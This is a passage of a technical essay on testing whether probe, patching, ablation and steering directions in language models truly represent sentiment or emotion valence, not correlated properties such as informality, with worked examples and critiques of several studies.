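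A classifier can misclassify restaurant reviews even if its direction represents sentiment, because the reviews' topic may shift all their activations along that direction and leave the old threshold in the wrong place. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can distinguish such a shift from a loss of information about sentiment.

In Tigges and colleagues' tests on sentences about a traveller's mood, accuracy depended heavily on the layer. In GPT-2 medium, the direction that k-means found from film adjectives was 47% accurate at several early layers, 95% accurate at layer 11 and 50% accurate at the last layer. Quoting only the best result would overstate how well the direction transfers. Tigges and colleagues also ask whether they found a universal sentiment direction or just the main component shared by several task-specific directions, and they suspect that it would split further.

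They also tested the direction on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. At intermediate layers of Pythia-2.8b, the readings of French words looked sensible, with "triste" (sad) among the illustrated phrases. The readings did not show this pattern in the first few layers, perhaps because the model splits French words into awkward fragments. They checked the results by eye and gave no accuracy figure. Even a good score would rule out only properties tied to English, such as particular spellings or word frequencies, because a translation preserves the topic, the characters' feelings, most of the tone and the unpleasantness of words like "sad".

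### Probes trained on their own mistakes

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues set out to show that accuracy doesn't establish what a probe represents. They used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 148 kinds of object. For each kind, they trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 images that the probe wrongly labelled as containing the object, for example a horse, and trained a second probe to separate these from other images without horses. None of the second probe's training images contained a horse. When tested on images that did contain the object and images of other objects, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The average cosine similarity between the two probes for the same object was 0.62, while the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same setting, had a similarity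 of 0.44.

The experiment shows that a probe can reach good accuracy without training on any examples of the concept. The researchers also conclude that ordinary probes depend heavily on spurious cues such as pasture, but the experiment doesn't quite show this on its own. Suppose a direction represents sentiment perfectly, and a probe using it makes mistakes only because of random noise. The complaints it misclassifies as praise are those the noise has pushed towards the positive end. A second probe trained to recognise these complaints would learn the same direction, so it would be similar to the first probe and accurate on real praise, even though neither relied on spurious cues.

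Their first alternative measure, "hard accuracy", gives more direct evidence. It is a probe's accuracy on test images whose background has been replaced with that of a random image. The ordinary probes fell from 82.9% on unaltered images to 55.1% on the altered ones, where chance is 50%. The difference of means fell from 80.4% to 53.5%. Some of the drop might be because the altered images look unnatural, but probes trained to match the outline of the object fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%. Those probes were the most accurate on the altered images, though a comparison on unaltered images would have ranked them last.

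The second measure, the segmentation score, is the share of the positive evidence that comes from the part of the image containing the object. It was 0.16 for ordinary probes and 0.23 for those trained on outlines. For text, one could average activations over the tokens of a review and calculate how much of the reading comes from the words that express the verdict. A low share would be harder to interpret than in an image, because a transformer can move information between tokens. Tigges and colleagues found that the model stores some sentiment information for later use at commas and full stops, which have no sentiment of their own.

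The third measure is robustness to changes that should make no difference, such as mirroring an image. If such a change moves the activation by Δ*z*, and *v* is the direction, the score is

1 − average of |*v*·Δ*z*| / |Δ*z*|

A score of 1 means that none of the movement was along the direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that language-model probes should likewise be unaffected by spelling errors, capital letters and even the choice of language. The score needs a random baseline, because a random direction in a 768-dimensional space would average about 0.97, and one in a larger space would average closer to 1. Their ordinary probes scored 0.938 or more on all four kinds of change, but 0.938, the score for a replaced background, is poor by that standard.

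### Accuracy on conflict texts

The most direct test of a sentiment direction is to measure its accuracy separately on conflict texts, and hard accuracy resembles this test. A direction that reads only sentiment should do equally well on conflict texts and on the rest, while one that reads only a correlated property should get nearly all the conflict texts wrong. That result would be more revealing than a score near chance.

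The table compares the tests for four directions in the two-property model, where the properties have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data. It gives selectivity on unseen texts, where control accuracy is 50%.

| Direction | Ordinary accuracy | Selectivity | AUROC within one register | Accuracy in a domain with no correlation | Accuracy on conflict texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment alone | 84% | 34 points | 0.92 | 84% | 84% |
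| Linear discriminant | 95% | 45 points | 0.84 | 61% | 23% |
| Difference of means | 94% | 44 points | 0.75 | 55% | 10% |
| Informality alone | 93% | 43 points | 0.50 | 50% | 2% |

The sentiment direction ranks last on ordinary accuracy and selectivity but first in the other three columns, with the largest differences on conflict texts.

Conflict texts are scarce in natural data. At a correlation of 0.9, a test set of 1,000 reviews contains about 50, so an observed accuracy of 80% on them has a margin of error of roughly 11 points. Researchers should report accuracy on formal praise and informal complaints separately. A misplaced threshold that labels everything positive gets 100% on the praise and 0% on the complaints, and the average of 50% would make the direction look uninformative.

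A direction that represents sentiment can also score low if the model doesn't understand the texts. If the model calls a courteous rejection favourable when asked directly, its activations may not contain the right answer for any direction to read. A high score is evidence that the direction doesn't represent the property the researcher reversed, but the direction could still represent another property that kept its usual relation to sentiment in the new texts.

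### Regressing the reading on several properties

Accuracy reduces each reading to right or wrong. A regression uses its size, and can estimate the effects of several properties at once:

reading = *β*₀ + *β*ₛ × sentiment + *β*꜀ × informality + error

Suppose that a sample of 100 reviews gives these average readings:

| Kind of review | Number | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Informal praise | 40 | 3.0 |
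| Formal praise | 10 | 0.0 |
| Informal complaint | 10 | 1.0 |
| Formal complaint | 40 | −2.0 |

Within either register, praise scores 2 points higher than complaints. With sentiment and informality coded as +1 and −1, the regression gives *β*ₛ = 1.0, *β*꜀ = 1.5 and *β*₀ = 0.5, so informality has a larger effect than sentiment. Across both registers, praise averages 2.4 and complaints average −1.4, and half the difference gives an apparent sentiment effect of 1.9. Almost half of that effect comes from informality.

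A direction that represents sentiment would have a large *β*ₛ and a *β*꜀ near zero, while one that represents the correlated property would have the reverse. Researchers can add terms for length, arousal or the average valence of the words. They can also add products such as sentiment × informality to test whether the effect of sentiment depends on the register. Strongly correlated properties make the estimates less precise. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors are 2.3 times as large as in a balanced grid of the same size.

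Errors in the labels are more dangerous because they bias the result. Suppose a direction reads only informality, informality correlates with sentiment at 0.9, and 10% of the informality labels are wrong at random. The true coefficients are 0 for sentiment and 1 for informality, but the regression gives 0.67 and 0.32. Sentiment gets the larger coefficient because its labels correlate more strongly with true informality than the faulty informality labels do. In a balanced grid, the same errors would leave the sentiment coefficient at 0 and only lower the informality coefficient to 0.8. The regression therefore works best on texts designed so that sentiment and informality are uncorrelated.

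### Negation

Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 examples with negated words to separate the sentiment of a phrase from the valence of its words. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you", a direction that tracks word valence should give negative readings at "fail" and "doubt" and a positive reading at "like", whatever words come before them. A sentiment direction should give the opposite signs once the model has processed the negation. Tigges and colleagues compared the readings at the negated words in layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2 small.

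| Method used to fit the direction | Readings that changed sign | Median size of the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 86% |
| Distributed alignment search | 96% | 107% |
| k-means | 96% | 69% |
| Difference of means | 89% | 45% |
| Principal components | 78% | 44% |

The sizes are relative to the initial reading. They presumably describe the new reading after its sign switches, because a reading has to change by more than 100% to switch sign. If so, a typical negated word had less than half its original strength along the difference-of-means direction, and slightly more than its original strength along the direction from distributed alignment search. The 2024 version of the paper lists only the three methods with the highest percentages.

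These results add to the earlier evidence that the direction doesn't represent word valence or negation alone. But there were only 27 examples, all short and artificial. If they were a random sample of negated phrases, the 78% for principal components would be compatible with a true rate from about 59% to 89%. A useful control would be to track the same words across layers in sentences without negation. If "fail" also changed sign in "You often fail", something other than negation would be causing the change between those layers.

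The negation test also covers only one way of reversing a verdict. Sarcasm, faint praise and phrases like "supposed to be fantastic" each need their own examples. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the direction's value at "good" in "The film was good, said nobody" can't reflect the words that follow. A direction that represents whether the described events are pleasant would also pass the negation test, because never failing is pleasant even if no one is evaluating it.

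### Emotion without emotion words

A stricter way to separate words from meaning is to remove the words that signal the sentiment. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) does this for emotions, using 96 short scenes that convey an emotion through the situation alone. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote the scenes himself. One describes a table laid for two, with an untouched plate, a man's photograph and a small urn. There are twelve scenes for each of eight emotions, four on each of three topics. The set also includes 96 neutral texts on the same topics. For comparison, Keeman used 80 existing texts with explicit phrases such as "I was devastated".

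Keeman trained linear probes on activations from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Some probes distinguished emotional scenes from neutral ones, and others identified which of the eight emotions a text conveyed. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

| Model | Emotional or neutral, no keywords | Which emotion, with keywords | Which emotion, no keywords | Which emotion, trained with keywords and tested without |
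|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, tuned | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 |

(Keeman compares the eight-emotion scores with a chance level of 12.5%, but that is chance for accuracy. For AUROC, it is 0.5.)

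The results show that the probes didn't depend entirely on emotion keywords, because such probes would have scored at chance on the scenes. Keeman also infers two separate mechanisms. One detects that a text is emotional, doesn't need keywords, and is complete within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. The other identifies which emotion it is, works better with keywords, and improves with model size. But the scores alone don't show that there are two mechanisms. Telling eight emotions apart is harder than telling emotional text from neutral text, so if a single representation became slightly noisier without keywords, the score on the harder task could fall while the score on the easier one stayed at its ceiling.

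The emotional scenes were also more vivid than the neutral ones, so Keeman wrote 24 detailed neutral texts about subjects such as watchmaking, caves and markets. A probe on the smallest tuned model labelled none of these texts emotional. It gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes. Vividness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the probe's results. But the 24 texts also left out human stakes, danger, urgency and relationships, so the probe might detect that something important is happening to a person. Detailed scenes with high stakes and little emotion would test this, though they may be hard to write.

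Text with its emotion keywords removed can still contain words that hint at its sentiment. Keeman checked the scenes against lists of emotion words and of positive and negative words, and found almost no matches. In the scene with the table, the only match was "cold", which described the coffee. "Urn" wasn't on the lists, but a classifier trained on word counts or static embeddings could easily learn to connect it with grief, so it would be a better baseline than a fixed list.

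A probe could also rely on topic. If scenes about bereavement appear in both the training and test data, it can identify grief by recognising bereavement. Keeman tested whether scenes with the same emotion clustered together across topics. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but he estimates that they had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting effects of the size he observed. Training a probe on two topics for each emotion and testing it on the third would be a more direct check. He also acknowledges that no independent panel rated the scenes.

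The last column of the table is the most relevant to sentiment directions, because researchers usually fit them to texts with obvious evaluative words. Probes trained on texts with keywords scored 0.05 to 0.12 lower on the scenes than probes trained on the scenes. They apparently relied partly on the keywords, although the activations contained enough information to do better without them. Probes trained on the scenes transferred better, scoring 0.924 to 0.961 on the texts with keywords.

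The near-perfect scores in the first column are weak evidence about sentiment, because joy and grief both count as emotional. In the earlier plane, that probe targets the axis separating valenced words from neutral ones, not the axis from negative to positive. The corresponding test for sentiment would take a direction fitted to "superb" and "dreadful" and apply it, without retraining, to pairs that contain no evaluative words, such as "I watched it again the next night" and "I left after twenty minutes".

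## Changing the direction inside the running model

A direction can separate praise from complaint in stored activations, even on conflict texts, without affecting what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers change activations along the direction while the model runs and compare the output with that of an unaltered run.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Let *h* be the activation at one layer and token, *d* the direction, and *h*·*d* the reading. Three common interventions change only the component along *d*.

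| Intervention | New activation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Directional patching | *h* + (*h*′·*d* − *h*·*d*)*d*, where *h*′ comes from another text | Does the model now treat this text like the other one? |
| Directional ablation | *h* + (*m* − *h*·*d*)*d*, where *m* is the average reading (or zero) | Does the model do worse without this text's own reading? |
| Steering | *h* + α*d*, where α is a chosen strength | Can a push along the direction change what the model writes? |

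In the earlier two-dimensional example, the direction was (0.8, 0.6). A positive review at (4, 1) had a reading of 3.8, and a negative one at (−2, 1) had a reading of −1.0. Patching the positive reading into the negative review moves its activation from (−2, 1) to (1.84, 3.88), where the reading is 3.8. From the same starting point, ablation moves the activation to (−0.32, 2.26), where the reading is the average, 1.1. Steering with α = 5 moves it from (−2, 1) to (2, 4), where the reading is 4.0, higher than for any of the four reviews.

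Patching sets the activation's value along the direction to one that a real text produced, although the resulting activation as a whole may be one that no text would produce. Steering can push the value beyond the range that real texts produce.

### Swapping readings between reviews

Tigges and colleagues patched Pythia-1.4b on pairs of positive and negative texts. Some pairs followed their film template, with adjectives from outside the training set. The other 460 pairs were Treebank phrases, drawn from the 83% that the model classified correctly. The researchers measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for positive next words minus its score for negative ones. In the table, a change of 100% means that the difference reversed sign but kept the same size.

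| Direction | Template: change in logit difference | Template: predictions flipped | Treebank: change in logit difference | Treebank: predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| k-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Each figure comes from the best layer for that method, which makes every method look slightly better than it is. For Treebank phrases, the best layers were near the middle of the model. If the direction represented only a property of individual words, one might expect the first layer to work best.

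The random direction is an easy control to beat. Pythia-1.4b's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so a random direction typically captures about 2% of the length of the difference between two texts' activations. Patching along it therefore changes almost nothing. A fairer control would be a direction along which the two texts differ as much as they do along the direction being tested, such as one for informality.

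Even a direction that changes the model's predictions may capture only part of the information the model uses. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues identified a group of attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that handle the film template. Patching these heads at the adjective and verb flipped 58.3% of predictions when restricted to the sentiment direction and 97% when applied to all directions.

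### The review's sentiment or the model's answer

Distributed alignment search flipped over three times as many Treebank predictions as logistic regression did, but it was the only method trained to flip predictions. It may therefore have found a direction that represents the answer the model is about to give rather than sentiment.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in which a direction trained on a single pair of examples can simply carry the second example's answer into the first. The paper recommends training the direction on many examples and testing it on different ones.

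Tigges and colleagues used training prompts that led to words such as "great" and "terrible", then tested the direction on Treebank prompts that led to "Positive" and "Negative", so the direction can't depend on one particular pair of output words. But it could still represent whether the next word will be favourable, which matches the review's sentiment in all these prompts.

Combining patching with the reversed instructions described earlier could show whether the direction represents the review's sentiment or the model's answer. Suppose we take the reading from a favourable review under the usual instructions, where the answer is "Positive", and patch it into a run on an unfavourable review with instructions to answer "Positive" for complaints and "Negative" for praise. Before the patch, the answer in that second run is also "Positive". The patch should change it to "Negative" if the direction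 represents sentiment, and leave it unchanged if the direction represents the answer. The test requires a model that can follow the reversed instructions.

This objection applies less to logistic regression and k-means, whose flip rates of 16.8% and 14.8% are lower but easier to interpret.

### Removing the direction

Tigges and colleagues also ablated the direction found by distributed alignment search in Pythia-2.8b, at every token and layer. On Treebank sentences that the model had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, and the logit difference shrank by 71%. Ablating random directions changed both by less than 1%. On 2,000 full IMDB reviews, half positive and half negative, accuracy fell from 100% to 57%. Chance accuracy is 50% in both tests.

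Shrinkage alone can't explain the errors. If every logit difference had shrunk by 71%, none would have changed sign and accuracy would still be 100%. The ablation must also have pushed some differences past zero, possibly by biasing the model towards one answer. Separate accuracies for positive and negative reviews would show whether there was such a bias.

Ablating a contaminated direction can cause just as large a drop. Consider the two-property model with a correlation of 0.9, informality twice as strong as sentiment, and unit noise. Suppose later layers classify sentiment using only the component along *a* and informality using only the component along *b*, so the model keeps the two properties separate. The table shows its accuracy on each property after ablation.

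| Direction ablated | Sentiment, ordinary texts | Sentiment, conflict texts | Informality, ordinary texts | Informality, conflict texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% | 98% | 98% |
| Sentiment alone (*a*) | 50% | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| Informality alone (*b*) | 84% | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| Difference of means | 49% | 97% | 56% | 97% |

On ordinary texts, ablating the difference of means destroys the model's ability to classify sentiment as thoroughly as ablating *a* does, even though the two directions are 61 degrees apart. Informal praise, at (1, 2), has a large reading along the contaminated direction, and subtracting it leaves (−0.08, 0.05), almost nothing of either property. Formal praise, at (1, −2), has a negative reading, so raising it to zero pushes the activation further towards praise, to (1.61, −0.90), which is why accuracy on conflict texts rises. Tigges and colleagues'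 results come from ordinary reviews, so they are compatible with either kind of direction.

### Sentiment stored at commas

When Tigges and colleagues ablated the direction only at commas in the Treebank sentences, accuracy fell 18 points, to 82%. Ablating it at every position lowered accuracy by 38 points, so they conclude that nearly half of the direction's effect passes through commas. Measured by logit difference, the share is about a quarter (18% out of 71%).

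They also replaced the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation. Accuracy fell to 81%, barely lower than when they ablated only the one direction. Most of the information the model used at commas for this task therefore seems to lie along that direction.

A second experiment used the stories about characters who love or hate parties, where the model predicts how one of them feels about an invitation. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, so Tigges and colleagues changed what the heads copied without changing which tokens they copied from. Swapping "loves" and "hates" at all tokens lowered the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the phrases before the commas lowered it by 38%, and patching only the commas and full stops by 37%.

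Punctuation mattered more when more irrelevant text followed each preference. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times as much effect as patching the phrases when there was no irrelevant text, and 1.15 times as much when there were 22 irrelevant tokens.

The relative effects of patching punctuation and phrases also varied between models. In Mistral-7b, patching punctuation changed the logit difference by 100% and patching the phrases changed it by 16%. In Qwen-7b, the figures were 36% and 32%, but patching everything changed it by 145%. The two separate effects in Qwen-7b add up to only 68%, so we can't treat them as shares of the total effect.

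These results are strong evidence against the simplest word-valence explanation. If the direction represented only the pleasantness of the word at each position, it would contain nothing useful at a comma, and ablating it there would not hurt the model's performance. The model must have moved information from the words to the comma.

But that information could still be word valence. The comma after "not bad at all" might store a favourable evaluation, or only the fact that an unpleasant word came before it. It could also store a character's mood, or the answer the model is likely to give. Patching at commas that follow negated phrases would help show whether they store the evaluation or only the valence of the individual words. In the party stories, the stored information concerns what a character likes, which is a different property from the author's evaluation.

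### Steering with a large enough push

Tigges and colleagues also steered GPT-2 small at the first layer, using a prompt that began "I really enjoyed the movie, in fact I loved it." As they subtracted larger multiples of the direction, up to 20, GPT-4 labelled more of the completions as negative, and the text stayed fairly coherent. They used only one prompt and warn that steering can produce activations unlike any that normally occur in the model.

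Pushing activations along a direction can change sentiment even when that direction is far from the sentiment direction *a*. If praise and complaints are 2 units apart along *a*, a push of 2 units along *a* turns a complaint into praise. A direction 80 degrees from *a* has only 17% of its length along *a*, so a push of about 11.5 units produces the same change in sentiment, but it also moves the activation more than 11 units perpendicular to *a*. If output becomes steadily more favourable as α increases, this therefore shows only that the direction has some component that affects the output.

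### An illusion in subspace patching

Patching can even succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a tiny network. Its input is a number *x*, its three hidden units have values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output is therefore *x*, and it comes entirely from the third unit.

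Let *x* be −1 for a complaint and +1 for praise. The complaint's hidden values are (−1, 0, −1). The first unit varies with sentiment but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so patching along either unit separately leaves the output unchanged.

The next patch is along the diagonal between the first two units' directions, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The readings are −0.71 for the complaint and 0.71 for praise, so the patch adds (1, 1, 0) to the complaint's hidden values. They become (0, 1, −1), and the output becomes 2 − 1 = +1, the same as for praise. The readings differ because of the first unit and the output changes because of the second, although the network normally uses neither.

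Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using sentences that name two people and stop just before saying which of them receives something. If Mary and John are out shopping and John hands over some milk, the model should predict "Mary" as the next word. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find directions for the order of the names, one in the hidden units of a feed-forward layer and one in the residual stream. The feed-forward layer has 3,072 hidden units but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on its output.

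The table shows how much the model's preference for the correct name fell (100% means no preference remains), followed by the share of predictions that flipped.

| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7%, 4.2% flipped | 140.7%, 74.8% flipped |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5%, 0.2% flipped | 127.5%, 63.1% flipped |
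| The whole activation | −8%, 0% flipped | 123.6%, 54.8% flipped |

(For the residual stream, they counted a component as disconnected if three attention heads known to matter for the task ignored it.)

In the feed-forward layer, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole layer slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, the effect remained in both checks. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a strong effect after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching in the residual stream and also checking the direction's role by other means.

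Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later components ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. Their example is the third unit in the tiny network, which carries the signal. The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector produces only 20% of the original effect, so this faithful direction would count as an illusion under Makelov and colleagues' test.

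That calculation leaves the vector shorter than length one. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it would make the problem worse, but in this network it helps. Patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) rescaled to length one gives the full effect. The rescaled test doesn't support Makelov and colleagues' example either, because the diagonal direction also passes it. Only one direction in the tiny network affects the output, so the test can't distinguish a faithful direction from an illusory one there. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden units can swap the two directions' roles.

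The two groups also disagree about the result in the real model. Wu and colleagues consider a 4% flip rate a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets over 90% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, and that three with an effect this size would be enough to change the model's answer. Both groups found that patching the residual stream flips at least 70% of predictions.

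Tigges and colleagues patched the residual stream, so this illusion is less likely to explain their results. Patching there doesn't help distinguish sentiment from a correlated property, which can also vary between texts and affect the output through the model's normal computation.

### When the model repairs the damage

Ablation can also miss a real effect because of self-repair, in which normally inactive parts of a language model take over when researchers disable another part. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier research that observed this.

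Suppose a sentiment direction normally contributes all 3 units of the logit difference. After ablation, a backup component reads the review's adjectives again and contributes 2.4 units, so the logit difference falls by only 20%. Ablating the direction at every later layer removes the backup's contribution only if the backup writes along that same direction. Freezing later components at their values from the unaltered run prevents the backup from responding, but it also blocks any normal effect that passes through those components.

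Tigges and colleagues suggest self-repair as one reason their interventions didn't account for all of the model's performance. A small effect from ablating a direction is therefore weaker evidence about that direction than a large effect.

### Ablation as a check on probes

Despite this weakness, a researcher proposed in 2026 making ablation a standard check on probes. The researcher argues that a direction should detect a behaviour and steer it, and that ablating the direction should stop the behaviour. The experiments covered refusal (declining a request) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

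According to the write-up, every direction could detect and steer the behaviour, but ablation often failed. For refusal in Gemma-2, ablating the difference of means *raised* the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while ablating the logistic regression direction lowered it. For sycophancy in Llama-3, the difference of means worked and logistic regression had no effect. (The write-up also gives the difference of means in Mistral an AUROC of 0.49, which is no better than chance and contradicts the claim about detection.)

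The researcher attributes the problem to properties such as formality and length, which vary within each class and correlate with the label. The researcher proposes finding the direction along which texts with the same label vary most, removing it, and fitting the difference of means again. The new direction replaces the old one only if their cosine similarity is below 0.80. Ablating the chosen direction must then change the behaviour in the expected way, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. In Gemma-2, the similarity was 0.54, and the new direction lowered refusal by 17 points.

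In the two-property model at a correlation of 0.9, texts with the same label vary most along *b*, and removing *b* leaves *a*. The similarity between the old and new directions is 0.49, so the procedure correctly chooses the new one.

At a correlation of 0.3, the similarity is 0.86, so the old direction stays. Ablating it lowers the model's sentiment accuracy on ordinary texts from 84% to 42%, and the direction passes the check. But its average reading still has the wrong sign on conflict texts. The 0.80 threshold is provisional, because the researcher chose it using the same results it was meant to sort. The check is useful for rejecting directions that a model doesn't use, but a direction that passes may still mix sentiment with something else.

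### Good news and bad news at different depths

Patching can also show where in a model a property matters. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, used it to compare good and bad news in three small instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. The 100 sets of prompts covered academia, careers and personal life. In one set, the writer is accepted into a PhD programme, is rejected from it, or just receives an email about it.

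Venkatesh ran the neutral prompt and replaced its residual-stream activations at one layer with those from the good or bad version. The outcome was the average log-probability of words such as "congratulations" and "thrilled" minus that of "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry". The effect peaked 53% to 66% of the way through the layers for good news and 14% to 27% of the way through for bad news.

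Venkatesh found that good news raised the score and bad news on the same topic lowered it in 69%, 80% and 85% of sets in the three models. A detector of topic alone would respond the same way to both versions, so topic can't be the whole explanation. Word valence could still be, because "accepted" and "rejected" also differ in valence. Venkatesh suggests that negative outcome words may be easier to recognise without context.

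The difference in depth is harder to interpret. The paper defines the patch effect as the change in score, and the peak as the layer where it is largest. Bad news should lower the score, so if the analysis kept the sign of the change, the peak would be the layer where bad news had the least effect in the expected direction. The result also depends on which tokens the patch covers. Replacing the activations at every token in any one layer would reproduce the output of the good or bad prompt exactly, so there would be no peak.

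Steering supports the account for good news but not for bad news. Venkatesh took the average difference between good-news and neutral activations and added it to 50 neutral prompts at a strength of 10. The score rose for all the prompts in two models and 92% in the third. The bad-news direction, taken from its own early peak, had a weak effect in the Qwen models and a strong effect opposite to the expected one in Llama.

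The good-news direction may not represent polarity either. It comes from comparing positive texts with neutral ones, so it can include the difference between valenced and neutral words. Most of the supposedly negative words in the score are neutral too, so a direction that made replies more effusive would raise the score. Two other word lists, which included words such as "sadly" and "failed", gave average differences of the same sign between good and bad news, but those comparisons don't show what the steering direction represents.

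### Testing both properties at once

A stronger design intervenes on sentiment and on each correlated property separately, and measures both behaviours every time. Changing sentiment should alter the model's verdict but not its register, and changing informality should do the reverse. The rows for *a* and *b* in the ablation table show this pattern, which is called a double dissociation. The row for the difference of means doesn't, because ablating that direction damages both judgements on ordinary texts.

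Measuring both the verdict and the register guards against a misleading result when one is easier to disturb than the other. If almost any intervention changed the verdict before the register, a sentiment direction would appear selective even if it weren't. But changing the informality direction would then also change the verdict, so the double dissociation would fail.

Neither Tigges and colleagues nor Venkatesh ran this comparison. Du and colleagues came closer when they steered tone, but they didn't steer sentiment to see whether the tone changed.

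The interventions also need to match in size. Giving them equal lengths may not achieve this, because in the two-property model praise and complaints are 2 units apart along sentiment, while formal and informal texts are 4 units apart along informality. One solution is to scale each intervention until it changes the behaviour it targets by the same amount, then compare the side effects.

A dissociation can fail even when the direction was fitted well. If the model's vectors for sentiment and informality aren't at right angles, ablating one removes part of the other. The model may also use informality as evidence about what comes next. Asking the model to classify a finished review would reduce this second problem, because its answer should depend less on how reviews in that register usually continue.

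Patching between carefully chosen texts doesn't require choosing a strength. Suppose we run a formal complaint, at (−1, −2), and replace its reading with that of an informal complaint, at (−1, 2). Along *a*, nothing changes because the two readings are equal. Along the difference of means, the patch moves the activation to (0.70, 1.06), and the model now classifies the complaint as praise, although neither text contains praise.

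## A worked case: valence in emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, extracted directions for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They reported that the main dimension along which these directions differ matches human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. This claim is about the valence of emotions rather than an author's opinion of a film, but many of the same correlated properties could explain it.

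### From 205,200 stories to one axis

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "desperate" and "nostalgic". For each emotion, they had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about a character who feels it, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They ran the stories through the same model and averaged the residual-stream activations over each story's tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is the average for its 1,200 stories minus the average for all the emotions.

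The assigned topic cancels out because every emotion has the same 100 topics. But a story of grief and a story of joy on the same topic usually describe different events, and those differences don't cancel out.

Sofroniew and colleagues then computed the principal components of the 171 vectors. The first accounts for about 26% of the variance, with joy and contentment at one end and fear and sadness at the other. Forty-five of the emotions also appear in a study in which people rated emotion words for pleasure and arousal. Across those 45, positions on the first component correlate with the pleasure ratings at r = 0.81, and positions on the second correlate with the arousal ratings at r = 0.66.

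With only 45 emotions, a standard 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 0.68 to 0.89. The figure is also limited because it is a correlation across 45 words rather than individual texts. A component that tracks only how pleasant the events in the stories are could also correlate strongly with the human ratings. If the component correlates with pleasantness at 0.9, and pleasantness correlates with the ratings at 0.9, the component will correlate with the ratings at about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, as long as the errors are unrelated.

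Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the result especially surprising. They think simple word embeddings might produce a similar structure, and they treat the result as a sanity check on the vectors.

### Removing what varies in neutral text

The raw vectors sometimes responded to properties that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, the researchers cleaned them in four steps:

1. Run emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and record the activations.
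2. Find the principal components of these activations.
3. Keep the top components, enough to account for 50% of the variance.
4. Subtract from each emotion vector its part along each of those components.

If *v* is an emotion vector and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the components, the cleaned vector is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*p*₁)*p*₁ − … − (*v*·*p*ₖ)*p*ₖ

For example, suppose valence, informality and good fortune are orthogonal directions, and an emotion vector has coordinates (1, 0.9, 0.9) along them. Neutral dialogues range from chatty to formal, but nothing very good or bad happens in them, so their main components include informality but not good fortune. Removing these components from the emotion vector leaves (1, 0, 0.9), which no longer responds to informality but still mixes valence with good fortune.

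Projecting out the components is a stronger remedy than balancing the stories for the properties those components capture. Balancing works fully only if the model represents those properties at right angles to valence. After the projection, moving an activation along any removed component doesn't change the reading.

The method does not remove properties that are constant across the neutral dialogues, including danger, loss and unpleasant words, or properties that vary only a little. If the neutral components account for 30%, 15%, 10% and 8% of the variance, the method removes only the first three, which together pass 50%. The fourth stays in the emotion vectors even if it correlates with valence. Because the neutral texts were conversations with an AI assistant, properties that vary mainly in fiction, such as how much a narrator describes characters' bodies, could also remain.

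The projection can also remove part of the model's valence direction, which the researchers want to keep. If that direction is 60 degrees from a removed component, only 87% of its length remains.

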